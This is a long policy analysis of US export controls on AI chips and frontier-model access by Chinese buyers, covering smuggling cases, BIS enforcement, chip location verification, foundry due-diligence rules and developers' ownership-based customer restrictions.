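Washington can cut off access to rented chips but not to chips already in China, so owning them is worth some trouble and a lot of money to Chinese buyers. They can have chips diverted to China through a declared customer in a third country such as Malaysia, or design their own and have a foreign plant make them. BIS restricts both routes but relies heavily on sellers and manufacturers to find out who their customers really are.

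### How diverted chips reach Chinese buyers

IFP estimates that smuggled chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, but most of the trade leaves no public trace. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a September study for C4ADS, reconstructs some of it from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records, and describes three pathways.

The first is direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The suppliers lacked the usual credentials, and the chips were a small part of multimillion-dollar contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

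The second pathway runs through traders in other Asian countries. Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than the price of one new eight-chip AI server.

The third is opaque corporate ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with a complex set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

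Excluding Megaspeed, these cases involve a few hundred chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. The study is therefore much better evidence of smugglers' methods than of the scale of smuggling.

Costello (2026), in a report for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions. Some Chinese military buyers openly named Nvidia products in notices on official military procurement sites. They have little reason for secrecy, since selling US-restricted chips is legal in China, as Epoch AI points out.

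A procurement notice shows what a buyer asked for, which is weaker evidence than a completed sale. Reuters found completed sales at four universities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. One was the Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites and bought a server with eight Nvidia A100s in July 2025. The A100 dates from 2020, and eight of them have less computing power than three H100s. That server is too weak to train a frontier model, but it could run simulations or a small model for guiding a missile.

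### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed was founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference of 50,000 chips is the main public evidence that some went to China. Epoch AI estimates that these chips would equal about 111,000 H100s, because most seem to be Blackwells.

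But the missing chips might have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't count. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

Megaspeed is also suspected of renting chips to Chinese customers from a data center in Malaysia and of having an ultimate parent in China. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. But buying the chips without a license was illegal if the ultimate parent was in China, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Investigators therefore have reason to look at Megaspeed's owners as well as its warehouses.

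US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), an automated news summary, says that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive.

What happened next is disputed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce also reportedly spent months holding up a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. These press accounts rely on leaks, and a call from a company's lawyer could be routine. If the accounts are right, though, a decision in Washington was the main obstacle in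 one of the largest known diversion inquiries, and more inspectors would not have removed it.

The Justice Department then asked Commerce for the case, according to a New York Times report cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The two departments confirmed in mid-November that Justice was leading a criminal investigation.

By then the case had also reached Nvidia's chief executive. Jensen Huang stepped down on November 12 amid reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang. Reports also said she had helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies, according to CyberScoop. Some accounts described her as a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, but two of President Trump's technology advisers publicly doubted this. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates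 Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export-control compliance.

On the day of the reinstatement, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Sellers now need a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred. As of early December, the listing and the criminal investigation were officially confirmed, but the claim that Megaspeed had sent chips to China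 was still an allegation.

BIS had to name several Megaspeed companies separately because it had suspended the Affiliates Rule. The listing changed little for new AI chips, because the remote access rule had already required licenses for shipments to all three countries four days earlier. BIS also can't use a listing to recover the 50,000 chips, wherever they are.

### Two criminal cases

Prosecutors have won convictions in smaller cases. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping documents to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, about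 0.3% of its median estimate for all smuggling.

The Supermicro case is much larger, but the allegations have not yet been proven. The Justice Department charged employees of the American server maker with diverting $2.5 billion of servers through an intermediary in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, $510 million of them went to China in April and May 2025 alone, and the intermediary couldn't have stored or used all the servers it was buying. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas to fool inspectors.

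Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90% of the diverted or missing computing power that Epoch AI could document. This may partly reflect what investigators and journalists notice, since a $4 billion buyer is easier to spot than someone smuggling a few chips. Even so, the concentration suggests that BIS could cover much of the known problem by closely watching a few dozen large buyers.

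### What BIS has for enforcement

BIS is a small agency for this job. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before, to cover licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. That budget is about 5% of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware. BIS had fewer than 600 employees before the increase. It posts only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer covered most of Southeast Asia.

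These officers, helped by agents who fly in from the United States, carry out end-use checks. They visit a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether it exists and has the goods it said it would have. BIS completed about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, but they covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In China, officers also need the commerce ministry's cooperation to visit anyone.

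A check shows BIS what was in the building that day. An owner who gets notice can borrow servers or set up dummies, and can ship real servers elsewhere the following week. To count as many as 136,000 chips, officers would have to read serial numbers at several sites and compare them with sales records, which takes days even if the owner helps. BIS can shift much of this work to sellers. According to Epoch AI, one broker told reporters that a $120 million order in China was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, though this evidently didn't prevent the sale.

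The law allows severe penalties. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Each willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also bar a company from American exports altogether. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip production equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached China's largest chipmaker through South Korea. The settlement was twice the value of the shipments.

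A fine like that mainly deters manufacturers, server makers and large distributors, which have assets and reputations to protect and whose cooperation BIS needs. It does little to deter a trader who can close one Hong Kong company and open another, or who lives in a country that won't extradite him. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends stronger and more consistent verification of intermediaries, along with joint work by BIS and Southeast Asian governments to find diversion networks. More officers abroad would help with both, and doubling their number would cost a small fraction of one large server order.

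### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A computer can check the location of every chip in a data center daily, while an inspector can visit only once or twice a year. Under the usual proposal, each chip would be made with a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its key and send it back. The landmark would check the signature and time the exchange. Because signals can't travel faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

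The random number prevents the owner from preparing answers in advance. The signature shows that the reply came from one particular chip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time limits how far away that chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers.

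The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Routing the traffic through a relay in Singapore wouldn't help a smuggler in Shenzhen, because the signal would still have to reach the chip and come back. A cautious regulator would also allow for radio links, in which signals travel at close to 300,000 kilometers per second. At that speed, 10 milliseconds gives a limit of 1,500 kilometers.

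A landmark in Singapore that gets a 10-millisecond reply can't tell whether the chip is in Malaysia or Jakarta. It can tell that the chip isn't in China, which is what BIS most needs to know. The check becomes harder the closer a country is to China:

| Landmark | Approximate distance to the nearest point in mainland China or Hainan | Longest round trip over fiber that rules out both |
|---|---|---|
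| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 830 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds |

Networks within a region often have a latency of 8 milliseconds. A limit of 1.4 milliseconds leaves almost no time for routers or for the chip to compute a signature, so a chip in Hanoi would often fail the check even when it is where it should be. BIS would need landmarks very close to the data centers in northern Vietnam, or would have to send people to check.

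If all 136,000 chips in the Megaspeed case had supported location checks, Nvidia could have determined in an afternoon whether 50,000 were missing. The alleged use of dummy servers would have failed, because a dummy server can't sign a response to the check.

The checks can't locate a smuggled chip if its new owner disconnects it from the internet. A missing reply is a useful warning, but chips also stop replying when they break or when a data center keeps them offline for security. BIS would need a way to confirm those explanations, such as requiring owners to return broken chips. Most chips already in China would remain uncounted, because their owners have no reason to install software that reports them. The checks also don't identify who is using a chip, so one that stays in Malaysia but is used all day by a Chinese company would pass.

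A smuggler could also try to extract a chip's key and put it in a device near the landmark. In 2025, academic researchers extracted similar keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the hardware, which a smuggler would have. Extracting one chip's key wouldn't matter much, but a method that worked cheaply on thousands of chips would make the check worthless until the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

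### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. As introduced, Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using whatever methods were feasible at the time. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had moved to an undeclared place or user, or that someone had tampered with its location check. The Commerce and Defense departments would also study further security features for later chips.

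The act is now part of the defense bill, which still had to pass both the House and the Senate as of December 9, 2026.

Nvidia opposes mandatory controls built into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and back doors would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent way into computers that hospitals and banks rely on. That is a good argument against a remote off switch, since a stolen master key could disable a country's data centers. It is much weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number, not to accept commands. Any added code can still contain flaws, and some opponents suspect that studying further features would lead to an off switch. Congress could address that suspicion by stating in the act that BIS may not require an off switch.

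Nvidia has also shown that the basic method is practical. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had built optional software for data center operators to monitor their chips, including their location. The software estimates location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. Smugglers won't install an optional tool, so it mainly helps honest operators find their own equipment. BIS could close that gap by requiring sellers to deliver chips with the location check switched on and to investigate any that stop responding.

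The direct cost should be low if manufacturers can use security hardware already in the chips. The landmarks are ordinary servers, and one message a day uses almost no network capacity. Costs would rise sharply if BIS demanded tamper-proof hardware, because new chip designs take years and 180 days would be far too short.

Lost trust could cost Nvidia more than the servers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Buyers elsewhere may not like telling an American company, and through it the US government, how many chips they have and roughly where. Operators already disclose much of this when they apply for export licenses, which weakens the objection. A system that reports only whether a chip has passed the check, and not its exact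 location or what it is running, would weaken it further.

On balance, a simple location check is worth requiring for new chips, along with visits to a random sample of sites and to places where many chips stop responding. Smugglers would have to defeat the check on every chip or explain why thousands had stopped responding at once, which is much harder than forging an invoice.

### Chips that foreign plants make for Chinese designers

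Location checks on American chips don't cover chips that foreign plants make for Chinese designers. Since 2020, US rules have barred foreign plants that use American technology from making chips for Huawei without a license. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) made by TSMC in Taiwan.

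TSMC had apparently made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not then on the Entity List. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo and several affiliates to the Entity List in January 2025.

The quantity of chips involved makes this one of the most important gaps. US officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million such dies for Huawei. A 910B has about a third of an H100's 8-bit speed, so two million working processors would equal around 650,000 H100s. Some dies must have been defective or lost in packaging, but one misidentified customer may still have supplied nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

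BIS responded in the same month as the Sophgo listing with a new rule for chip plants, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Until then, plants had relied largely on what customers told them, plus a few warning signs, such as an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and that customers might misstate a design's performance. Some contracts stopped the plant from examining the design file. A customer could also order modest dies from a plant and have another company package them together into a much more powerful chip.

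The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. When a plant or packaging company ships a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced technology, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data center chip under entry 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption in three ways.

The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and a plant can accept their own statements about their chips' performance. BIS also created a category of authorized designers for companies that are headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no parent in a restricted region. The plant has to vet these designers and send BIS a quarterly report of its sales. The vetting form covers warning signs, such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying.

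The other two ways depend on who packages the chip. If the plant does the packaging itself outside the restricted regions, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Otherwise, one of 24 approved packaging companies can attest to the same thing. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

A plant calculates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors that its process fits into a square millimeter. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million, so a die of 200 square millimeters counts as about 18 billion transistors, well below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as about 36 billion, which is over the limit, so the presumption stands. BIS therefore wants whoever assembles the final product to provide the count.

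### How the remote access rule narrowed the exemptions

The packaging exemptions helped small designers that didn't have approved status. But a Chinese company could also exploit them by setting up a designer in Southeast Asia, keeping each order below the transistor limit and using a plant in South Korea or Taiwan. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews, the purpose of the November 2026 change is to close this gap.

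According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule removes both packaging exemptions for certain designers, depending on where they are located or where their ultimate parent is headquartered. ETNews reports that the change covers designers in China, Russia and the other countries that already needed licenses for advanced AI chips, as well as the five countries the rule added. A Singapore designer can still apply to BIS for approval, but a company headquartered in a restricted region can't, so its chips now need a license.

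The change also affects many chips that aren't made for AI. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has about 19 billion transistors. Before November, an attestation from TSMC or an approved packager would have been enough to overcome the presumption. According to ETNews's account of the rule, a new batch would need a license, even though the chip wasn't designed for data centers. The rule lets BIS see every advanced logic chip that a Chinese company orders abroad, which would have exposed the Sophgo orders much sooner. But BIS's small staff will also have to review many license applications for phone and car chips.

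BIS could reduce this burden by having an independent laboratory test finished chips, as it already requires for H200 sales to China. A phone processor that measured far below the performance limits could then ship without a license. The laboratory would have to test the final package, since the transistor count is mainly a proxy for performance.

The designer exemption also leaves a gap. From April 13, 2026, authorized status was supposed to last only 180 days after a designer applied for full approval, but a Federal Register notice that month postponed the change until at least December 31, 2026. Until the change takes effect, a designer headquartered in Taiwan can have advanced chips made without BIS vetting it first, if the plant reports the orders. A Chinese company could use a Taiwanese firm as a front, or hold it through several minority stakes that leave the firm without a Chinese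 parent. TSMC would then have to work out from a questionnaire who was behind the order, and it apparently missed this with Sophgo.

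## Access to frontier models through foreign subsidiaries and resellers

A company that can't get advanced chips can still pay to use a model that runs on them. American developers keep their best models on their own or a cloud company's servers and sell access through an API. Many of the arguments about rented chips come up with models too, but there is less law on models than on chips, and the developers have written most of the rules.

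### Whether access to a model is an export

Suppose engineers at Kallang Compute, the Singapore cloud firm whose chain of majority owners ends in Shanghai, use an American model to help write software. They send prompts to a server in Virginia and get code back, while the model's weights stay on the server. Under the reasoning in BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinion letters, Kallang has bought a service and the developer has exported nothing, so the headquarters test does not apply. The same would be true if Kallang were on the Entity List, because a listing restricts dealings in items subject to the EAR. A developer's lawyers would probably turn away a listed customer anyway.

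Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a legal essay from the summer of 2026, finds more support for this reading in a 2016 BIS rule. In that rule, BIS explained when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, which triggers the deemed export rule. It wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Someone who uses a model through an API never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

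The most obvious objection is that customers can use a model's answers to train a rival, so access gives away some of the technology. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the EAR still exclude that version from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make releasing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one. Some members of the U.S. Congress seem to draw a similar line. A definition in H.R. 8283, a House bill, describes API access as access that doesn't let third parties obtain, modify or host a closed model.

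An individual answer could still be an export. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's output may be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. If Kallang asked how to build a restricted chipmaking tool and the model supplied unpublished details, the developer would have sent those details to Singapore. This theory could matter for a few dangerous subjects, but it doesn't cover a subscription that engineers use to fix bugs.

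### The order of June 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months.

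Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that certain exports now need a license. The June 12 letter covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within a day, the company had shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't quickly identify which customers were foreign nationals.

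Commerce lifted the order after 18 days. On June 26 it let a list of trusted American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining restrictions, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide on July 1.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls of this kind. Its legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a section of the EAR on military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, but that power doesn't settle whether using a model counts as exporting it. A company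 sued over the order on June 23, but Commerce dropped the restrictions a week later, so a court may never need to decide that question.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's side. Export controls have long covered software and know-how as well as goods, and if officials believed that a flaw could give foreigners a cyber weapon, the cautious choice was to stop access first and argue later. That is a fair defense of an emergency order, but it would be a weak basis for the permanent license requirement that a rule on Chinese customers would need.

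Washington has gained considerable practical control over model releases since then. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Anthropic's experience turned a nominally voluntary review into a licensing regime that Congress never authorized. The administration completed a framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. As far as outsiders can tell, the government uses the reviews to decide when a model is safe to release, but not which companies may subscribe afterwards.

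### The sales to Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026, within days of the Mythos reversal, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the 1260H list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being listed doesn't by itself restrict exports. In *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the sales were "entirely legal, and that is the problem".

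Both companies confirmed the sales, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. OpenAI said it doesn't offer its models inside China but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its terms of service allow sales in Singapore and Hong Kong and forbid customers from training rival models on the outputs. It added that location restrictions alone can't stop such training, because sophisticated customers get around them.

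OpenAI also told the newspaper that in June it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting what it suspected was such training, and that it reported the matter to the government. This gives both sides some support. OpenAI's monitoring caught a problem, and the company could cut the customer off at once. But Alibaba's affiliates had already been using the models before the suspension, and the public learned of it because a reporter asked.

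The news strengthened calls in Washington for the government to restrict models as it does chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, argued that companies based in China should not get the most advanced American models, wherever they connect from. His position would extend to models the headquarters test that BIS already applies to chips. Tencent's Singapore subsidiary currently needs a license to buy one H100 but not to use a model that thousands of H100s helped to train.

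There is a reasonable case for allowing the sales. Tencent publishes games around the world, and a Singapore office that uses an American model to translate dialogue or answer customers raises no military concerns. The developer keeps the weights, can log what the customer does and can change the terms later. Each such customer also has a little less reason to pay a Chinese developer. The case is weaker for software engineering, because a team in Singapore can just as easily use a coding assistant on software for the parent company in Shenzhen.

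### How the developers' rules differ

Anthropic has the strictest published rule of the three. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it barred companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies headquartered in places where it doesn't sell, such as China, regardless of where they operate. Its main reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer. Anthropic also said it didn't want them to use its models to compete with American and allied companies, so it has a commercial interest in the restriction as well as a security argument for it.

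| Developer | Rule on location | Rule on ownership | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No sales in China | Bars majority Chinese-owned companies everywhere | Stricter enforcement from July 2026, further technical safeguards in October |
| OpenAI | No sales in China | Accepts some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere | Suspended Alibaba-affiliated API users in June 2026 |
| Google | Sells in Hong Kong and Singapore | No general bar on Chinese owners | Defended its existing terms in July 2026 |

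Google's rule on location is looser than export law in one respect, since the EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China.

Anthropic's ownership rule is in some ways broader than anything BIS applies to chips. If two Chinese companies own 30% and 25% of Kallang, Kallang probably passes the headquarters test. Anthropic counts ownership by "companies" from unsupported regions, so the natural reading is that it adds the two stakes and refuses to serve Kallang because they total 55%. This closes the gap BIS leaves for minority owners.

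If Kallang's 60% owner is itself 60% Chinese-owned, Kallang's status is less certain under the percentage alone, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts indirect stakes. But Anthropic's broader wording, which covers ownership structures that subject a company to control from China, probably bars Kallang. The startup that moved from Hangzhou to Singapore would be the hardest case, because no Chinese company owns it and Anthropic would have to decide whether having founders with family in China leaves it subject to Chinese control.

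A private company can make that judgment more easily than BIS can, because it doesn't need specific facts that would stand up to an appeal and can refuse a customer without giving a reason. But it can also refuse Kallang on a hunch, with no appeal, and Kallang can then buy a similar model from a competitor the same day.

Enforcement has been difficult even for Anthropic. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including the payments firm Ant, had used Claude through foreign subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds. *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) says Ant gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. Ant is large and well known, so the failure to stop it earlier suggests Anthropic had not been checking ownership very thoroughly. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms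 Confront Dire Future* described American developers and the government as clamping down aggressively on such tactics.

### Cloud platforms and resellers

Large companies often buy models through a cloud provider that already hosts their data, which makes it harder to check who owns them. Anthropic's 2025 restriction also affects customers who buy through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The cloud provider signs the contract and sends the bill, so it knows the customer's name and payment details, but it may never have asked who owns the company. Anthropic, which set the ownership rule, may not see the customer's name.

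Google's cloud business sells Anthropic's Claude as well as Google's own models. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can therefore be allowed to use Google's models but barred from using Claude on the same account. Google would have to enforce Anthropic's stricter rule against a customer it is willing to serve itself. Cloud providers can do this if the developer insists, but they have little commercial reason to check customers carefully.

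Resellers make the problem worse. A software company may build a writing tool or a coding assistant on several models and sell it to thousands of businesses. Each model developer sees one customer with a lot of traffic, and the businesses using the tool may never have read the developer's terms. Developers can require resellers to pass the terms on and to identify their largest users. But a small reseller in a third country may not comply, and the developer will usually find out only when the traffic starts to look strange.

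### The control on weights and its removal

BIS once wrote a rule specifically for models. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 on the control list, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is about 30 times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. A developer would have needed a license to send such weights to any foreign country, unless an exception applied.

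The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in the rule that it chose to control weights because they are the part of a model that is expensive to reproduce. Developers often publish the basic design, or competitors can work it out. BIS also thought that storing weights abroad carried some risk of theft, even in a friendly country. It planned to judge applications by the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient accepted.

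A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to certain weights made outside the United States, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised them to ask whether the customer planned to take the model out of the country.

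The license requirement exempted open weights. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, copies spread worldwide and licensing can't undo that. The exemption made legal and practical sense, but it meant a file that needed a license would stop needing one as soon as its developer published it.

BIS never enforced Entry 4E091 and removed it in November 2026. The removal made no difference to the Singapore sales, because the entry would have required a license to copy a model onto a server in Singapore, but not to let a Singapore customer use a copy in Virginia. The entry might have affected developers who wanted servers near their Asian customers. Those developers now have to consider only the general rules on end users and end uses.

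China drafted its own limits on exporting model weights in October 2026. Such limits affect Chinese developers differently from their American competitors, because many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while American developers mostly sell access. If Beijing exempted published weights, as Washington did, its limits would leave much of this distribution unaffected. Otherwise, foreign users could lose access to future Chinese models, although they would keep the copies they already had.

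The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its November rule as covering "chips and servers", although the title of its press release refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology", which sounds as if it includes models. The rule could still affect some model sales indirectly. If a developer used a data center in Singapore to answer Tencent's prompts, it would arguably be providing computing power "for" Tencent, but the rule would apply only above its threshold of about 758 H100s. It would not apply to a developer that answered the prompts from Virginia.

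### What Washington could do about model access

Leaving the matter to developers costs the government nothing and lets each company respond quickly, as OpenAI did with Alibaba. It also puts the strictest developer at a disadvantage. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company's ownership rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of the affected customers could move to OpenAI or Google. Reddie points out that this approach lets companies control access to a strategic technology when their commercial interests don't always match the public's. OpenAI and Google defended their current discretion in July, and companies that sell in Asia generally have reason to prefer it.

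Mandatory customer checks would reduce the advantage sellers gain by not asking who their customers are. The Commerce Department could revive its 2024 proposal for cloud companies and extend it to anyone who sells access to a frontier model, including resellers. Sellers would have to find out who ultimately owns each business customer and report any that are Chinese-owned. These checks alone would not stop anyone from buying access, but they would have revealed the Singapore sales long before a newspaper did, and they would help developers enforce their existing terms.

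The burden of ownership checks depends mainly on how many customers sellers have to check. Checking every student who pays for an API key would be unreasonable. A spending threshold of, for example, $10,000 a month would exempt nearly all individuals, but sellers would also need to notice when many small accounts belong to one company. Some foreign customers would resent giving their ownership records to an American seller, and a few would choose a Chinese model that they can download without identifying themselves. Reddie favors combining user vetting with monitoring, technical safeguards and government oversight, arguing that no single defense will be enough.

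A license requirement would go further by giving the government the final decision. The version closest to McGuire's position would require a license when a company that fails the headquarters test wants to use a model above a set level of capability. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could still use an older or weaker model for customer service without a license. The requirement would bind every American developer equally, so none could gain by being lax. The hardest part would be setting the capability level. Training operations are easy to count, but developers get more capability from each operation every year. Test scores track capability more closely but are easier to manipulate.

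Volume of use is another possible trigger. A limit on how much a company can use would let a Singapore office use a model to answer email, but prevent use heavy enough to improve a rival model or support thousands of engineers. The limit would need to cover the combined use of a company and its affiliates across all model developers, so it would depend on the same central reporting as a per-customer limit on rented chips. It would also do little to stop a military user who needs only a few good answers.

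The June order gives some idea of the harm a badly drawn requirement could do. Commerce restricted access for every foreigner, and as a result Americans lost access too. Chatham House notes that the order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. A requirement based on a company's headquarters would affect far fewer customers, and developers would have time to identify them. Developers would still lose sales, and the security benefit would shrink whenever Chinese models caught up, as Kimi K3 nearly did in July.

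Such a requirement probably needs an act of Congress. The president might try emergency powers instead, since Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the exemption for informational materials in those powers would be a bigger obstacle for models than for rented chips, because the text a model writes looks more like a publication. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the executive branch a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. Senator Josh Hawley's S.321 goes further and would bar American developers from advancing China's AI capabilities. A bill that broad could cover the sale of model access, and quite possibly a good deal of ordinary research. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it in January as introduced but no further along.

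Of these choices, ownership checks for large customers are the best place to start, followed by a license requirement for the most capable models once Congress authorizes one. The checks are useful even if Washington later allows the sales, because nobody outside the developers currently knows how much access Chinese companies buy or what they use it for.

Restoring the control on weights would address a different risk by letting BIS require good security before a developer puts a closed frontier model in a foreign data center. It would also cover a foreign company that trains a closed model in the United States and wants to take it home. The Biden administration supported this control, but Trump's BIS said the larger rule it belonged to "stifled American innovation". Developers would also have to seek permission, or qualify for an exception, before serving customers abroad from servers near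 them.

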